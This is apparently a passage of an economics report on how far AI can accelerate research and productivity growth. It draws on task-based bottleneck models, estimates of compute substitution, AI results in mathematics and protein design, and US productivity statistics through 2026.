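AI can achieve most of this gain without being infinitely fast. If it does half the work 100 times faster, research speeds up 1.98-fold, close to the maximum of 2. Making the AI even faster would hardly help, but extending it to 90 percent of the work would speed research up about 9-fold. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law.

### Laboratories with a budget

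Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, extends this reasoning to laboratories that can choose how to spend their money. (He is the economist who proposed the burden of knowledge, not Charles Jones.) Machines do some research tasks and people do the rest. "Machines" here include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. If a laboratory spends its budget as well as it can, then:

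**rate of progress = c × budget ÷ (γ × machine cost^(1−σ) + (1−γ) × human cost^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))**

Here γ (gamma) is the share of research tasks that machines do. The two costs are what the laboratory pays for one unit of work on a task, done by a machine or by a person, so the machine cost falls as AI improves. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now applies to research tasks, and the lower it is, the more slow tasks hold back the rest. c depends on how far the field has advanced.

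Dario Amodei has suggested thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a given task. In Jones's model, the return to a small improvement in machines equals their share of research spending. Equipment, buildings and materials make up about a third of that spending in rich countries. If all of it counts as machines, making them 1 percent more productive speeds up progress by about a third of a percent. The return shrinks as machines improve, because they do their tasks so cheaply that their share of spending falls.

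With σ at 0.5, infinitely productive machines would speed up progress 2.25-fold. If AI could do only half of the machines' work, and the rest still needed telescopes or centrifuges, the speedup would be 1.44-fold.

These gains are larger than Amdahl's law would give. Unlimited speed on a third of the work would make a simple sequence of steps only 1.5 times as fast. In Jones's model, the laboratory also moves the money it saves on machines to the remaining tasks and gets 1.5 times as much done on each, so the total gain is 1.5 times 1.5, or 2.25.

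AI can do much more if it also takes over tasks from people. The next table starts from a laboratory where machines do half the tasks and receive a third of the spending, with σ at 0.5. Each figure is the factor by which the rate of progress rises. Jones gives most of the figures in the last column, and the rest of the table follows from his formula.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Machines 10 times as productive | Machines 100 times as productive | Machines infinitely productive |
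|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |

Jones counts AI as transformative if it accelerates growth tenfold, because growth rose by about that much in the Industrial Revolution. No AI, not even a data centre full of geniuses, could pass this test without taking over slightly more than half of the tasks that people now do in research. If it took over 80 percent, machines would have to become only about ten times as productive.

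These figures describe the initial jump in the pace of research, before the problems get harder. With β at 3.1, a 2.25-fold jump eventually raises technology by only about 30 percent, and even a 225-fold jump raises it less than sixfold. Jones points out that if AI raised growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, rather than about 15 times. Growth could stay at that higher rate only if AI kept improving.

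### How strong the limits are

A 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones gives some support for setting σ at 0.5. They estimated how the abilities of different team members combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and found that σ was below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median field. But these estimates come from differences between people, and machines may combine with people differently.

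Jones also points out that his computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, a task that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence against a σ well above 1, but it doesn't distinguish 0.5 from 1 very well, because even with σ at 1, a billionfold improvement in a task that made up 5 percent of research would speed up progress less than threefold.

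Whether σ is 0.5 or 1 matters a great deal when AI does most of the thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that σ is 1 and that thinking accounts for 70 percent of research effort. A thousandfold increase in thinking then raises research effort about 126-fold. If σ were 0.5 and everything else stayed the same, research effort could not rise more than 3.3-fold, however much thinking AI did.

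Better tools can also create new work for people. In a discussion of Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall notes that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the work. Even if some fields advance quickly, slow ones can hold back the whole economy, because production also has weak links.

### Drug trials and mathematical proofs

Jones expects AI to speed up drug development only modestly. Suppose design and analysis take 30 percent of the time and money needed for a new drug, and laboratory tests and clinical trials take the rest. If AI did the design and analysis instantly and at no cost, each drug would arrive 1.4 times as fast. Jones's formula gives a gain of about 2 times, because a drug company can spend its savings on the remaining steps.

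For a single drug, the lower figure is probably closer, because measuring five-year survival takes five years however much money the company has. But the company could use its savings to run more trials at once, so more drugs would arrive each year even though each would take as long as before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that fixed delays of a few years would postpone rapid progress but not prevent it.

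Running more trials in parallel works if the trials are independent. It helps much less if researchers need the results of one trial to design the next, because they have to wait again in every round.

AI could also make slow steps more productive without making them faster. If it doubled the share of drugs that succeed in trials, the same number of trials would produce twice as many treatments. This can count as higher productivity in Jones's model, but a calculation based only on how long each step takes would leave it out.

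In pure mathematics and software design, thinking makes up nearly all the work. If AI could do 99 percent of the work without limit, research would go 100 times as fast in a simple sequence of steps, and up to 10,000 times as fast in Jones's model. The last 1 percent might be deciding which theorem is worth proving or what a program should do. Doubling that remainder to 2 percent would halve the speedup in a simple sequence, to 50-fold.

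Most fields lie somewhere between these two. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) write in *AI in Science* that AI's usefulness varies between fields and between the stages of a project. They contrast biology, which has plenty of data, with physics, where the anomalies that might lead to a new theory are rare. They argue that AI is already a strong aid to design, while its help in coming up with questions is subtler.

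### Automating the remaining tasks fast enough

The share of slow tasks can keep falling, which is why Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks do not rule out explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Tadepalli works out a condition of this kind for AI research. Even with unlimited AI, human researchers hold total effort to a maximum:

**maximum research effort = human researchers ÷ (human share of tasks)^(1/(1−σ))**

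With σ at 0.5, halving the human share of tasks quadruples the maximum. The human share never has to reach zero. It only has to fall fast enough for the maximum to rise more quickly than research gets harder. Ignoring duplication, that means:

**percentage fall in the human share for each 1 percent improvement in technology > β × (1−σ)**

If β is 1 and σ is 0.5, each doubling of technology has to eliminate more than 29 percent of the remaining human tasks. If β is 3.1, it has to eliminate more than 66 percent. Meeting this condition isn't enough, because there must also be enough AI to do the automated tasks. But if the condition isn't met, the tasks left to people eventually slow research down, however much AI there is.

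Automating almost all research therefore may not make growth explode. If the human share stopped falling at 3 percent, research effort could rise at most about 1,100-fold. Growth would be very fast for a while, then slow as the problems got harder.

The best evidence on speed comes from software. The capability return has to exceed 1, and Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45. The next table shows the return recalculated for other values of σ and for both of his estimates of the share of remaining human work that AI takes over each time its time horizon doubles.

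| σ between research tasks | 60% of remaining work per doubling | 30% of remaining work per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.61 | 3.5 | 1.4 |

If the 60 percent figure is right, AI is taking over software research fast enough even if no task can substitute for another. With the lower figure, whether it is fast enough depends on σ. The return exceeded 1 in 85 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, so this part of the argument for explosive growth looks fairly strong for work done on a computer.

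A direct count of automated tasks would be better. Anthropic has divided its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one. But according to Tadepalli, it has published only totals, so outsiders can't tell how the remaining human work is spread across tasks.

Nobody has comparable evidence for the rest of research, and tests of AI on computer tasks can't show whether robots will soon run a laboratory. With β at 3.1 and σ at 0.5, a fixed number of researchers could sustain TFP growth of 1 percent only if the human share of research tasks fell by about 1.6 percent a year. For growth to keep rising, the human share would have to fall faster and faster. If machines took over research tasks at the pace that Jones and Tonetti estimate for production, 1.7 percent a year, they would do little more than offset the rising difficulty of research.

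### Computing power as a slow step

AI research has a physical limit because researchers have to test their ideas on chips. A company can replace human researchers with AI, but better software doesn't by itself give it more chips for experiments, so automating human tasks quickly doesn't remove this limit.

How much slow experiments limit the gains depends on whether more thinking can make up for running fewer of them. A large team of AI researchers might design its tests more carefully, or learn from small models what others learn from large ones. Sceptics reply that many ideas eventually need a large and expensive test.

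Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and computing power from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies respond to such a change by using far more computing power per employee, one can probably substitute for the other easily.

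By this method, σ is 2.58, so researchers and computing power can easily replace each other. But AI models also grew much larger, so an experiment close to the size of the latest model needs far more computing power than it used to. When Whitfill and Wu measured experiments relative to the size of those models, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

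The table shows what different values would imply if AI replaced human researchers completely and the number of chips stayed fixed. The middle column assumes that researchers and computing power start with equal weight, and the last column ignores duplication.

| σ between researchers and computing power | Gain in research effort from 1,000 times as many researchers | When software research alone leads to an explosion |
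|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | β below 0 |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | β below 0 |
| 1 | 32-fold | β below 0.5 |
| 2.58 | 330-fold | β below 1 |

A β below 0 would mean AI research gets easier as software improves. Human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. So if σ is below 1, a loop that relies on software alone almost certainly runs down. If σ is above 1, the outcome depends on software's β, and published estimates of it fall on both sides of 1.

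Neither estimate of σ is reliable. The four companies together provide only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power that went into experiments, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training. They acknowledge that this assumption treats the number of large experiments as constant, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power for experiments and other work outside final training runs.

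The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data since 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculate computing prices differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 and the first estimate are on opposite sides of the threshold that matters most in their model.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps with AI replacing some of the human researchers to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling both helped a great deal but doubling either alone hardly helped, σ would be low.

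A low σ would hinder a loop that includes chips much less, because more and better chips would allow more experiments. AI might also get better at predicting the behaviour of large models from small ones, though Whitfill and Wu's second version treats the benefit of such predictions as fixed. If experiments a thousandth of the size became good enough, the same chips could run a thousand times as many.

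### Which ideas researchers look for

The models discussed so far treat research as a fixed list of tasks that AI can do faster. AI may also change which ideas researchers find, and two recent models suggest that this could reduce some of the gains.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models new ideas as combinations of old ones. Edison, for example, combined his light bulb with the idea of a gas distribution network. In the model, firms choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations fail more often but bring larger advances when they succeed. AI makes all combinations easier to find, especially distant ones.

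In the model, firms may at first respond by attempting more radical research. But AI also helps their rivals. An inventor earns a monopoly profit only until someone else produces a better product, which happens sooner with more AI. A radical discovery also opens up more new paths for competitors than a small one does. Once AI does enough of the research, these effects can outweigh the advantage of radical research, and firms return to small improvements.

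Growth can still rise, because it depends on both how often discoveries arrive and how much each one adds. If discoveries came twice as often but each added a third as much, growth would fall by a third. If each added two thirds as much, growth would rise by a third. Bazzichi and colleagues find both outcomes in their simulations, which illustrate the mechanism but don't forecast how large the effect will be.

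Firms go back to small improvements only if radical discoveries create more opportunities for rivals. Without that assumption, more automation never makes firms less ambitious. The mechanism also applies only to research that firms do for profit, so public funding could offset much of the effect.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026) model AI as condensing existing knowledge into an amount that people can absorb and combine into new technology. Researchers need enough knowledge to build on, but too much keeps them from thinking clearly. AI relieves this burden of knowledge, but it may also filter out something that later proves valuable.

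Faster progress in AI makes researchers more productive when the knowledge that reaches them is very scarce or very abundant. Mi and colleagues call the range in between an "AI trap", where researchers lose more from missing ideas than they gain from a lighter burden, so each one contributes less to growth.

Faster AI progress raises long-run growth even in the trap. In the model, the economy settles at a growth rate proportional to the rate at which AI improves. If each researcher becomes less productive, a larger share of the workforce does research to make up for it.

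This conclusion assumes that only people can have original ideas, which is already hard to defend now that AI has generated mathematical proofs. An AI that does the combining itself would have less need to condense the literature for a human reader, so it could avoid much of the trap. The danger is more serious in fields where people still choose the questions and rely on AI summaries of others' findings.

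## What AI has done to research so far

AI has changed mathematics more than any other field. Mathematicians need no laboratory, so they avoid most of the slow steps that hold back other research. In 2021, AI systems still struggled with word problems from primary school (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). In November 2026, they proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the spacing of the prime numbers.

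A proof raises TFP only after somebody turns it into a method that works on a real computer or in a real factory, and firms use that method. The evidence that AI has sped up research is very strong for proofs, but it gets weaker with each step towards products that people use.

### Hundreds of open problems

Quanta Magazine dates the first historically significant proof by an AI model to 20 May 2026. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August, and on 6 October the company released 722 papers on 372 open problems.

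Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63 percent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. For 42 percent, OpenAI also supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The company withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

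One of the 372 problems was the Unique Games Conjecture. Some tasks, such as dividing a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them, take too long to solve exactly, so programmers settle for approximations. The conjecture implies that for many such tasks, even slightly beating the standard approximation is as hard as finding the exact answer. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

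Later that month, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and holds that the most extreme focusing of waves can only be brief. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents the result together with the Kakeya conjecture, which follows from it and concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle in every direction. The journalist 张 (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, reports that the model produced the proof on 18 October and that a Lean version followed the next day.

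Work on the Riemann hypothesis illustrates how quickly AI has advanced in mathematics. Any counterexample would have to lie in a certain strip of the complex plane, and mathematicians had never ruled out more than a sliver of it. OpenAI's October release ruled out a quarter. About six weeks later, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge used his company's models to prove a generalised form of the whole hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The remaining problems in mathematics presumably get harder as the easier ones are solved, but so far AI has improved faster than the problems have become harder.

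Most of the October proofs were also cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. The model attempted about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results. If failures cost as much as successes, each result cost about $1,000 to $11,000. At the upper figure, the whole release would have cost about $4 million, enough to pay 40 mathematicians $100,000 each for a year.

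That calculation leaves out the cost of developing the model, and some problems took far more computing. In September, OpenAI produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort used roughly 10,000 AI agents and that OpenAI executives put its cost in the "millions of dollars".

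Competition between the companies has also produced a clear case of duplication. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP differ. This problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives both bounds, and Anthropic's is stronger. Economists set λ below 1 to account for this kind of duplication, in which separate efforts produce nearly the same discovery. If several developers keep aiming similar models at the same famous problems, total research effort will grow much faster than the number of new results.

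### Why mathematics came first

A mathematician who distrusts an AI's proof can have a computer check it, often within a day. Developers can use the same kind of check in training, by having a model attempt many problems and reinforcing the attempts that pass. Well-known open problems in mathematics are also stated precisely, so it is clear in advance what counts as a solution.

In a March 2026 conversation published by OpenAI, the mathematician Terence Tao and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, described AI as most useful where researchers can verify its work. They also thought that frontier research still depended on human judgement and creativity. Their view on verification has held up well, but by October their view on creativity looked outdated, at least for problems that somebody had already stated.

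In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Gary Marcus (2026), a critic of the AI industry's claims, considers two explanations for the October results. The model could be a real step towards general intelligence, or OpenAI could have found a clever way to exploit a field where a computer can check the answers, with no benefit elsewhere. He thinks the company has published too little about its methods to tell. The second explanation already looks too strong, since OpenAI's general-purpose models have also designed working proteins. But the proteins are a much less impressive achievement than the proofs, so the benefit outside such fields may still be much smaller.

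### What a theorem is worth outside mathematics

Many of the new theorems confirm what people already believed. The October release included a proof that a computer with very little memory gains nothing from making random choices, which Aaronson says no one seriously doubted. AI also proved a conjecture he made with Andris Ambainis in 2009. The proof rules out a class of quantum speed-ups that most experts never expected to find, and Aaronson (2026) says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that it doesn't change how engineers build quantum computers. Leech and colleagues rate the practical value of October's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis as "none". That result lets programmers remove random choices from some algorithms, but the random versions were already fast.

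Faster algorithms are the most likely exceptions. The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies, and since the 1960s the best method had taken about n log n steps for n data points. OpenAI's October result replaced log n with log n raised to a power just below 1, about 0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, this saves less than a trillionth of the steps.

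Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI made a large improvement in November, reducing the number of steps to about n times the square root of log n. For a billion points, that would mean about 5.5 times fewer steps. But the formula ignores constant factors, which could cancel the entire gain on a real computer.

Suppose they don't, and that Fourier transforms take up 5 percent of the world's computing, a figure chosen only for illustration. A 5.5-fold speed-up would then free about 4 percent of all computing power. Computing earns about 3 percent of income in the United States, so the direct, one-time gain in TFP would be roughly 0.13 percent, or less than two months of growth at 1 percent a year.

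The direct gain from a faster algorithm could be a poor guide to its eventual value, because faster algorithms sometimes make new products possible. The fast Fourier transform of the 1960s helped to create digital audio and modern medical imaging, though these took decades to arrive and nobody could have predicted them from the computing time it saved at first.

Matrix multiplication is a better test of research productivity, because mathematicians have long summarised progress on it in a single exponent. The time needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as n raised to that exponent, so a lower exponent means a faster method for large matrices. Between 1990 and 2024, researchers lowered the best known exponent from about 2.376 to about 2.371. OpenAI's model then lowered it to 2.25, a reduction more than twenty times as large as the one researchers had made in those 34 years.

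The same problem shows how abruptly a line of research can end. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the true exponent, so no further work, human or automated, can lower it. It proved a similar limit for the Fourier transform. Researchers can still reduce the constant factors, which for matrices would bring most of the practical benefit. The earlier record-setting methods would have been slower than ordinary ones on any matrix that real computers handle, so programmers never used them. OpenAI's method works quite differently. If it turned out to be practical, it would directly help AI research by speeding up the operation that neural networks perform most.

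Some results were surprising. In October an OpenAI model disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which hundreds of papers rely on. The hypothesis says roughly that, for a large class of logic problems, no method is much faster than trying every possibility. The disproof may help researchers find better algorithms, but 张 notes that using it to speed up computing in practice will take much more work. Aaronson expects some faster algorithms to break encryption now in use, and replacing that encryption would cost firms money before it brought them any benefit.

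Human understanding is another slow step. After the October release, Aaronson wrote that hardly anybody had understood any of the proofs. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help, but the model could assemble the claims she needed from different parts. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

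A proof that nobody understands loses much of its point for a mathematician, but the lack of understanding matters less for the economy. A programmer can use a faster algorithm without following the proof, and an AI that found the algorithm can probably write the program too. Understanding matters more when a proof contains a technique that could solve a practical problem, because a person or another AI has to notice the connection.

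### Proteins that bind and drugs that work

Usually only an experiment can check a computer's answer to a question in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes one such check. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins, which is often an early step in developing a drug. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs (10.9 percent) attached to their targets, including at least one for each target, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

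Specialised models have done better. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a model built only for protein design, reported a success rate of 19 percent. In May 2026 the research institute Biohub reported rates of 36 to 88 percent for small binding proteins, confirmed in laboratory experiments. The next table converts these rates into the average number of designs a laboratory must test per success.

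| Model | Designs that bound | Tests per success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 with specialised models | 10.9% | 9 |
| RFdiffusion, original paper | 19% | 5 |
| Biohub's model | 36–88% | 1–3 |

The comparison is rough because the teams used different targets, and some proteins are much easier to bind than others. Still, if each test costs about the same, a laboratory that needs two tests instead of five gets more than twice as many binders for its money. This gain in research productivity came from the specialised models and applies to one step of drug discovery. GPT-6.2, a general model, can do much of the same work but has not been shown to do it better.

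OpenAI's models did much better when they started from antibodies that already worked. They rewrote the binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. They also produced 272 altered fragments of five antibody drugs, 179 of which still bound. OpenAI's newest internal model scored 43.7 percent on a computer test of protein design, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion, but laboratories have not yet tested those designs.

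AI can also produce hypotheses faster than anyone can test them. Researchers working with PerturbAI and Scripps Research had thousands of AI agents analyse existing data from millions of mouse brain cells, and the agents identified possible biological mechanisms in 32 minutes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) adds that scientists still have to test them. The analysis raises research productivity only if the agents' ideas are better than the ones already waiting to be tested, and scientists can't judge that from the speed of the analysis.

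A protein that binds its target still needs years of development before it can become a drug. Heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* reports that drug development in the United States usually takes 10 to 15 years, so designs from November 2026 would normally reach patients in the late 2030s. The clinical evidence so far is about drugs that older AI systems helped to design.

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group that took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, so it could easily change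 in a larger trial.

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues found that AI-discovered drugs had passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, 80 to 90 percent of the time, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 percent passed, roughly the same as other drugs. Few drugs had been tested, especially in the second phase. But if the pattern holds, AI has become good at designing safe molecules without getting better at choosing which biological process to interfere with. Companies would save money on early trials, but each approved drug would still require as many of the larger, more expensive later trials as before.

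### Scientists who use AI

Most scientists use AI for smaller jobs than designing a drug. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a November 2026 report on more than 1,800 scientists, found that 68 percent had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. Of the scientists who answered its survey, 98 percent expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. That isn't very surprising, because the report covers people who had chosen to use ChatGPT.

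Studies of published papers are better evidence because they measure what scientists did. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects more than a year earlier.

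AI probably didn't cause all of that difference, because scientists with large grants, good data and skilled assistants are more likely to use AI and would have published more anyway. The study also covers several decades of AI methods, most of them older than ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about the newest systems.

Its other main finding, which matters more for growth, is that research using AI covered a range of topics about 5 percent narrower than research that didn't, and led to 22 percent less engagement between scientists. AI methods need a lot of data, so scientists who use them may concentrate on questions that already have plenty. That would increase duplication and so lower λ. A 5 percent decline is modest next to a threefold increase in papers, but it could do more damage than its size suggests if the neglected topics are the ones that would have led to new fields.

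Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, studied writing instead. They searched about two million preprints, papers that scientists post before a journal accepts them, for signs that a language model had helped write them. Authors who seemed to have started using a language model posted about a third more papers on a server used mainly by physicists and computer scientists, and over 50 percent more on servers for biology and social science. The increase was largest for researchers in Asia, many of whom have to write in a foreign language.

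A third more papers could mean a third more discoveries, or researchers could be spreading the same number over more papers. Kusumegi and colleagues give a reason to suspect that quality has suffered. Elaborate prose used to be a sign of a good paper, but among papers written with a language model's help, journals and conferences were less likely to accept those with the most elaborate prose.

Even on the most generous reading, the effect on growth would be limited. If every scientist produced a third more and each paper was worth as much as before, TFP growth would at first rise from 1 percent to about 1.3 percent. With β at 3.1, the rising difficulty of research would gradually erase that increase in growth, leaving TFP about 10 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. For a larger effect, AI would have to keep making scientists more productive.

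### More code, fewer additional products

Software firms record almost everything their programmers do, so economists can compare the work that goes into a product with the software that results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

At the top of that range, programmers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release involved more than twice as much coding. Some of the additional code may have improved the products instead of increasing the number of releases. Weak links would produce the same pattern, because people also have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and persuade customers to try it. If these steps happen one after another and AI sped up only the coding, the two figures imply that coding was about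 36 percent of the work behind a release. Even infinitely fast coding would then increase releases by no more than about 56 percent. The limit would be higher if the typical programmer's activity rose by less than 180 percent.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) per developer doubled. The share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra code was not obviously worse.

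The order makes this result hard to interpret, because people who must double a count can often do so by dividing the same work into smaller pieces. A low reversal rate rules out bad changes, but not harmless ones that no customer wanted, since those also stay in the program. The study is good evidence that AI can double the amount of acceptable code, at least at one determined firm, but it doesn't show that customers got twice as much useful software.

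### Where research productivity has risen

Economists usually measure research effort as spending divided by a researcher's wage. If a thousand AI researchers together cost as much as one person, they count as one researcher, and their discoveries show up as higher research productivity rather than more research. To show such a rise in productivity, a study has to measure both what the research cost, including AI, and how much progress it produced.

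The mathematical results come closest to showing that AI has raised research productivity. AI has solved hundreds of problems at a small fraction of what people would have cost, and nobody disputes how to measure progress in matrix multiplication. Even if developing the model had cost a thousand times as much as running it, its owners can spread that cost over the model's other uses. But few firms use the technology yet, so these gains add almost nothing to TFP growth.

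Protein design has probably become more productive too, because laboratories need fewer tests to find a protein that binds. But this is one early step in drug development, which as a whole will be more productive only when the same spending on trials yields more approved drugs.

The studies of scientists show an increase in the number of papers, but they don't measure what the research cost or how far it advanced any technology. A threefold increase in papers could therefore accompany a large rise in research productivity or no rise at all.

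Of the software figures, the 30 percent rise in releases most closely measures what reaches the market. If firms achieved that rise without spending more on programmers and AI combined, they became more productive at making software. It is less clear whether customers gained, because downloads did not rise correspondingly, and a program that nobody installs adds nothing to TFP.

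## What growth figures and forecasts can show

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Labour productivity has grown noticeably faster since 2023 than in the 2010s, and many people credit AI. Most economists who have examined the figures attribute only a small part of the increase to it. The figures are also too noisy and cover too few years to show which of the four views in this report is right.

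### The latest productivity figures

Productivity growth in a single quarter is almost useless for answering this question. The Bureau of Labor Statistics states it as an annual rate, which magnifies every fluctuation about fourfold. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives that quarter's rate as 3.6 percent overall and 0.3 percent in manufacturing. For the third quarter of 2025, the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a rate of 4.9 percent, although productivity had risen only 1.9 percent over the previous twelve months. Fortune (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley's economists thought much of that jump was cyclical.

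Averages over several years are more informative. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) compares three periods using data from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

| Period | Growth of output per hour | TFP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Growth in output per hour has risen by one percentage point since 2023, but TFP growth has risen by only 0.2 points. Firms' investment and their more intensive use of existing workers and machines together contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly double the earlier figure.

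More intensive use of workers and equipment can look like better technology. A restaurant that fills up serves more meals per cook, even if its cooking methods haven't improved. In *Total Factor Productivity*, the San Francisco Fed tries to remove this effect. In the year to mid-2026, TFP rose by 1.1 percent without the adjustment and fell by 0.4 percent with it. American technology probably didn't get worse, so the fall is better evidence that the series is imprecise over a single year.

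Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, contrasts labour productivity growth of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 with growth of only 0.2 percent over the year, an earlier figure from the San Francisco Fed's adjusted measure. This comparison exaggerates the difference. Frey describes both numbers as labour productivity, but the San Francisco Fed adjusts TFP, which also leaves out the gains from giving workers more equipment. He also compares one quarter with a whole year. Still, the later figures support his main point that there is no sign of a technological boom in TFP.

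### Investment in data centres

When a company builds a data centre in the United States, the construction work counts towards GDP at once, whether or not the AI inside ever makes anyone more productive. Once the building is running, it also adds to the country's capital. If capital earns a third of income, 10 percent more capital per hour of work raises output per hour by about 3 percent but leaves total factor productivity unchanged.

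In the San Francisco Fed's figures for the year to mid-2026, capital grew by about 3 percent and hours worked by less than half a percent. On the same assumption about capital's income, the extra capital accounts for about 0.9 percentage points of the 2 percent growth in output per hour. The 0.9 points cover all capital, not only data centres.

An investment boom can raise labour productivity only while capital keeps growing faster than hours worked. If total factor productivity doesn't rise too, each additional machine adds less output than the last, and firms eventually stop buying more.

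For now, the AI boom mostly adds to demand. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, describes a steep rise in spending on data centres and their chips. This spending has pushed up the price of memory chips and even overall inflation. In June, Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) reported that some officials saw clearer evidence of this extra demand than of widespread productivity gains. The Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, took the same view in November. *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'* (Schneider, 2026) reported that he expected productivity to ease price pressures only "in the future" and gave no date.

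### How much economists attribute to AI

Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. They find that adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. They think AI will probably have large and lasting effects later. They published the paper in November 2026 but did most of the analysis in June.

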